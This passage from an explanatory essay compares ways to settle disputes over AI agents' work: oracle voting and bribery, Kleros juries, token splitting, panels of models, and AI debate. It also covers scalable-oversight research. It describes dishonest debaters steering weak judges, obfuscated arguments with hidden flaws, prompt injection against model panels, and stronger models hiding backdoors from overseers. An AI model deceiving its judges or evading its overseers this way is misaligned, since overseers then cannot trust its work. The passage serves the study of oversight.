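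An outsider can also exploit the rule with a bribe that costs nothing, which Vitalik Buterin described in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Suppose each voter gets $10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise, and everybody knows that a flight with a 19-hour stopover was inconvenient. The operator publicly promises $11 to anyone who votes "convenient" and loses. A voter's earnings are then:

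| | Majority votes "inconvenient" | Majority votes "convenient" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "inconvenient" | $10 | $0 |
| Vote "convenient" | $11 | $10 |

Voting "convenient" pays more in both columns, so the false answer wins if all the voters follow their own interest. The operator then owes nothing, because nobody who voted for that answer lost. In practice, the voters must believe that the operator has the money, and some would vote honestly anyway.

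### Kleros and its appeals

Kleros, an arbitration service on Ethereum, draws a small jury for each case instead of polling all token holders. For the flight, a contract would hold the operator's fee, and either side could call for a ruling:

1. People who want to serve deposit Kleros's token, and the system draws jurors at random. A larger deposit gives a larger chance of selection.
2. The jurors, often three of them, read the evidence and vote.
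3. The losing side can appeal by paying for a new jury of twice the size plus one, so that three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31.
4. After the last appeal, jurors who voted for the final ruling receive fees and part of the deposits of those who didn't.

Appeals to larger juries protect against an unlucky draw of jurors. If 30% of the jurors are corrupt and each votes independently, a jury of three has a corrupt majority 21.6% of the time, a jury of seven 12.6% and a jury of 15 only 5%. A briber also has to be ready to pay more people at each appeal, and doesn't know who they will be.

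But larger juries help only if most people in the pool are right. If 60% of them share a mistaken view, the chance of a wrong ruling rises from 64.8% with three jurors to 78.7% with 15. And because the final ruling decides which jurors get paid, a first-round juror does best by voting the way they expect a later, larger jury to rule. Each round also takes more time and money. At $10 per juror, three rounds would cost $250, about three times the $83 difference between the two fares.

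Kleros makes its strongest case for small cross-border contracts, where going to court would cost more than the contract is worth. Its jurors can also read evidence about a single job, which suits a complaint about a report or a booking better than a vote by a whole network. But like UMA's voters, they earn their fee by agreeing with others.

### Splitting the token

Neither system has a remedy when most of the money votes for a lie. EigenLayer's answer, from the white paper on its EIGEN token, is to let everybody else leave. In the paper's example of a service that reports the price of bitcoin as one dollar, this would work roughly as follows:

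1. A majority of the stakers sign the false price.
2. A challenger puts up a deposit and creates a second version of the token, in which the stakers who signed have lost their stake.
3. Holders, exchanges and services decide which version they will treat as the real one. If they choose the new version, the liars keep a majority of a token that nobody wants.

The design uses two linked tokens so that people who only hold or trade the token don't have to follow every dispute. Stakers use one, which can split, and everyone else can hold the other without immediately choosing a side.

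Defenders of splitting argue that it removes the protection liars get from being in the majority. UMA relies on the market to punish a corrupt majority by selling the token, while a split takes the stake of only those who lied. Splitting works when anyone who looks can see the lie, because the honest version is then the obvious choice.

The suit doesn't meet that condition because reasonable people disagreed about it, so a split might have left two rival tokens, each with its own ruling. Exchanges would also want to support the version that other exchanges support, so the guessing game would recur among them. A split doesn't recover money that has already been withdrawn in another currency.

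### Panels of models

AI models can vote much more cheaply than people, and they hold no bets unless someone gives them some. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* starts from UMA's structure, which uses cheap automation for ordinary questions and human arbitration for the rare disputed ones. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) studies language models as an aid in disputes, and warns that a small group of token holders could influence outcomes if voting power is too concentrated.

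Fortytwo, whose models rank one another's answers, gives each model a reputation that sets how much its ranking counts. Larin and colleagues update it after each round as

new reputation = α × old reputation + (1 − α) × accuracy in this round.

With α at 0.9, getting a round completely wrong lowers a model's reputation from 0.8 to 0.72. In the paper's own tests, misleading text in the prompts lowered the panel's accuracy by 0.12% and a single model's by 6.20%. Such a panel might therefore resist the hidden instructions on the airline's page better than one judge.

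Their paper also ties a model's influence to its agreement with the consensus. When there is no answer key, as with a report's tone, the only model to notice a problem loses influence, just as a UMA voter loses stake for voting against the majority. Copies of the same model, or models that learned from the same text, may make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them can be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges.

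### Debate as a dispute game

Votes and panels don't require anyone to explain their answer. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that uses explanations. Two AI models take opposite sides of a question and make short statements in turn, each trying to expose the other's errors. A judge, who may know much less than either model, decides which side gave more true and useful information. The winner gets the reward, so in training both models learn whatever wins debates.

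In the flight example, one model would argue for the 12:40 departure and the other for the 06:05. The first might claim that a passenger on the early flight must reach the airport before public transport starts, and the second might answer that a night bus goes there. The judge can't assess the whole booking but can look up one bus timetable. As in a halving search, the two sides narrow a large disagreement to a point small enough for a weak judge to check.

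The paper's theoretical argument compares debate to a game. No short list of moves can prove that White can force a win from a given chess position, because Black could answer each move differently. But if two perfect players play the position out, a judge only needs to recognise checkmate at the end. Similarly, a judge with limited time who hears a perfect debate can in principle settle any question that a computer with limited memory could answer, however long that computer ran. In complexity theory terms, debate reaches the class PSPACE, while a judge who checks a single written argument reaches only NP.

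The paper also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six pixels of an image recognised the digit 59.4% of the time. When two players, one of them lying, took turns choosing which six pixels to reveal, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them.

The weak point of a debate is its judge. A referee in a dispute game executes the last disputed step and gets the same result whoever presents it, so an honest party that plays on time always wins. A human judge can misread a timetable, prefer the more fluent speaker or share a common misconception. Even a judge who is right about 99 out of 100 kinds of small question may decide more than 1% of debates wrongly, because the dishonest side can steer the debate towards the hundredth kind. A dishonest party in a dispute game can steer too, but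 the referee will correctly execute whichever step it picks. Irving and colleagues rely on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that survives. Whether this holds for human judges has to be tested by experiment.

### How much work honesty takes

Playing a debate perfectly may require searching an astronomical number of possibilities, so an honest model that is very good but not perfect could lose. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs to do only about as much work as the task takes, even against an opponent with far more computing power.

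Suppose an agent reads 200 reviews of an airline and reports that most passengers were satisfied. Each review needs a small human judgement, and the rest is counting. In a debate, one model publishes its label for every review, a second model picks one label it thinks is wrong, and a human judge reads only that review. An honest model on either side has to label all 200 reviews, but the judge would still read only one if there were 20,000.

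People don't always agree about a review, so the protocol also covers judgements that vary. The first model states the probability that a person would call the review satisfied, and the second objects if the number is off. The judge settles this by asking several people. About 100 answers are usually enough to estimate the probability to within 0.1. Smaller errors go unnoticed, so the guarantee holds only if the final answer is insensitive to them. If 101 of the 200 reviews were positive, the claim that most passengers were satisfied would not meet that condition.

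Debate works when the task follows a procedure that both sides can carry out. Many arguments have no such procedure, and a dishonest model can write a long argument with a flaw that nobody, including itself, can find. The honest opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the bad step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find, with a debate between two models. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives a probability for each without having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick an estimate that it says is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim until a person can judge it.

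Suppose the argument needs ten independent claims to be true. The estimator suspects a flaw somewhere and gives each claim a probability of 93%. The probability that all ten are true is then 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion, even though the estimator hasn't identified a false claim. If the prover hid a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, it has no good way to show which estimate is too low.

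The guarantee again requires stability. A conclusion that depends on 1,000 claims has a probability of about 90% if each claim is 99.99% likely, but only about 37% if each is 99.9% likely. The judge would need thousands of human answers to tell 99.99% from 99.9% for a single claim. The paper shows that, under the stability assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. A true claim may still lose if all the arguments for it are fragile.

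### Experiments with debate

Most early tests of debate used reading comprehension, because the experimenters knew the right answer and could keep the text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued for two possible answers to questions about long stories that the human judges hadn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing only one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

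*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. A weaker model acting as judge improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were exact, so part of the judge's evidence came from a simple computation that neither debater could fake.

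Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. It also beat a judge answering alone on reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the text, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

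People with strong opinions are harder to help as judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people assess factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Debate improved their judgments by 4 to 10% compared with a single AI adviser. The gain was largest for people who already held mainstream views, up to 15.2% on the Covid-19 claims, compared with 4.7% for sceptics. These claims still have accepted answers, which the researchers used to score the judges.

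*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an overseer succeeds when it is much weaker than the model it oversees. With a skill gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, the overseer succeeded in 51.7% of debates, but in only 10% of games where it had to find a backdoor that the stronger model had hidden in a program. The backdoor game is much closer to checking an agent's work than the debate is.

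None of these experiments asked a judge to decide whether an agent had acted properly on a real task. A test could plant known faults in recorded runs, such as an ignored fare or an undeclared payment, and have two models argue over the record. A debater who cites the fare list could attach the hashes that link it to the root the operator published for the run. The judge could then confirm that the list came from the committed record, as the marked quotations let judges confirm that a quote came from the story.
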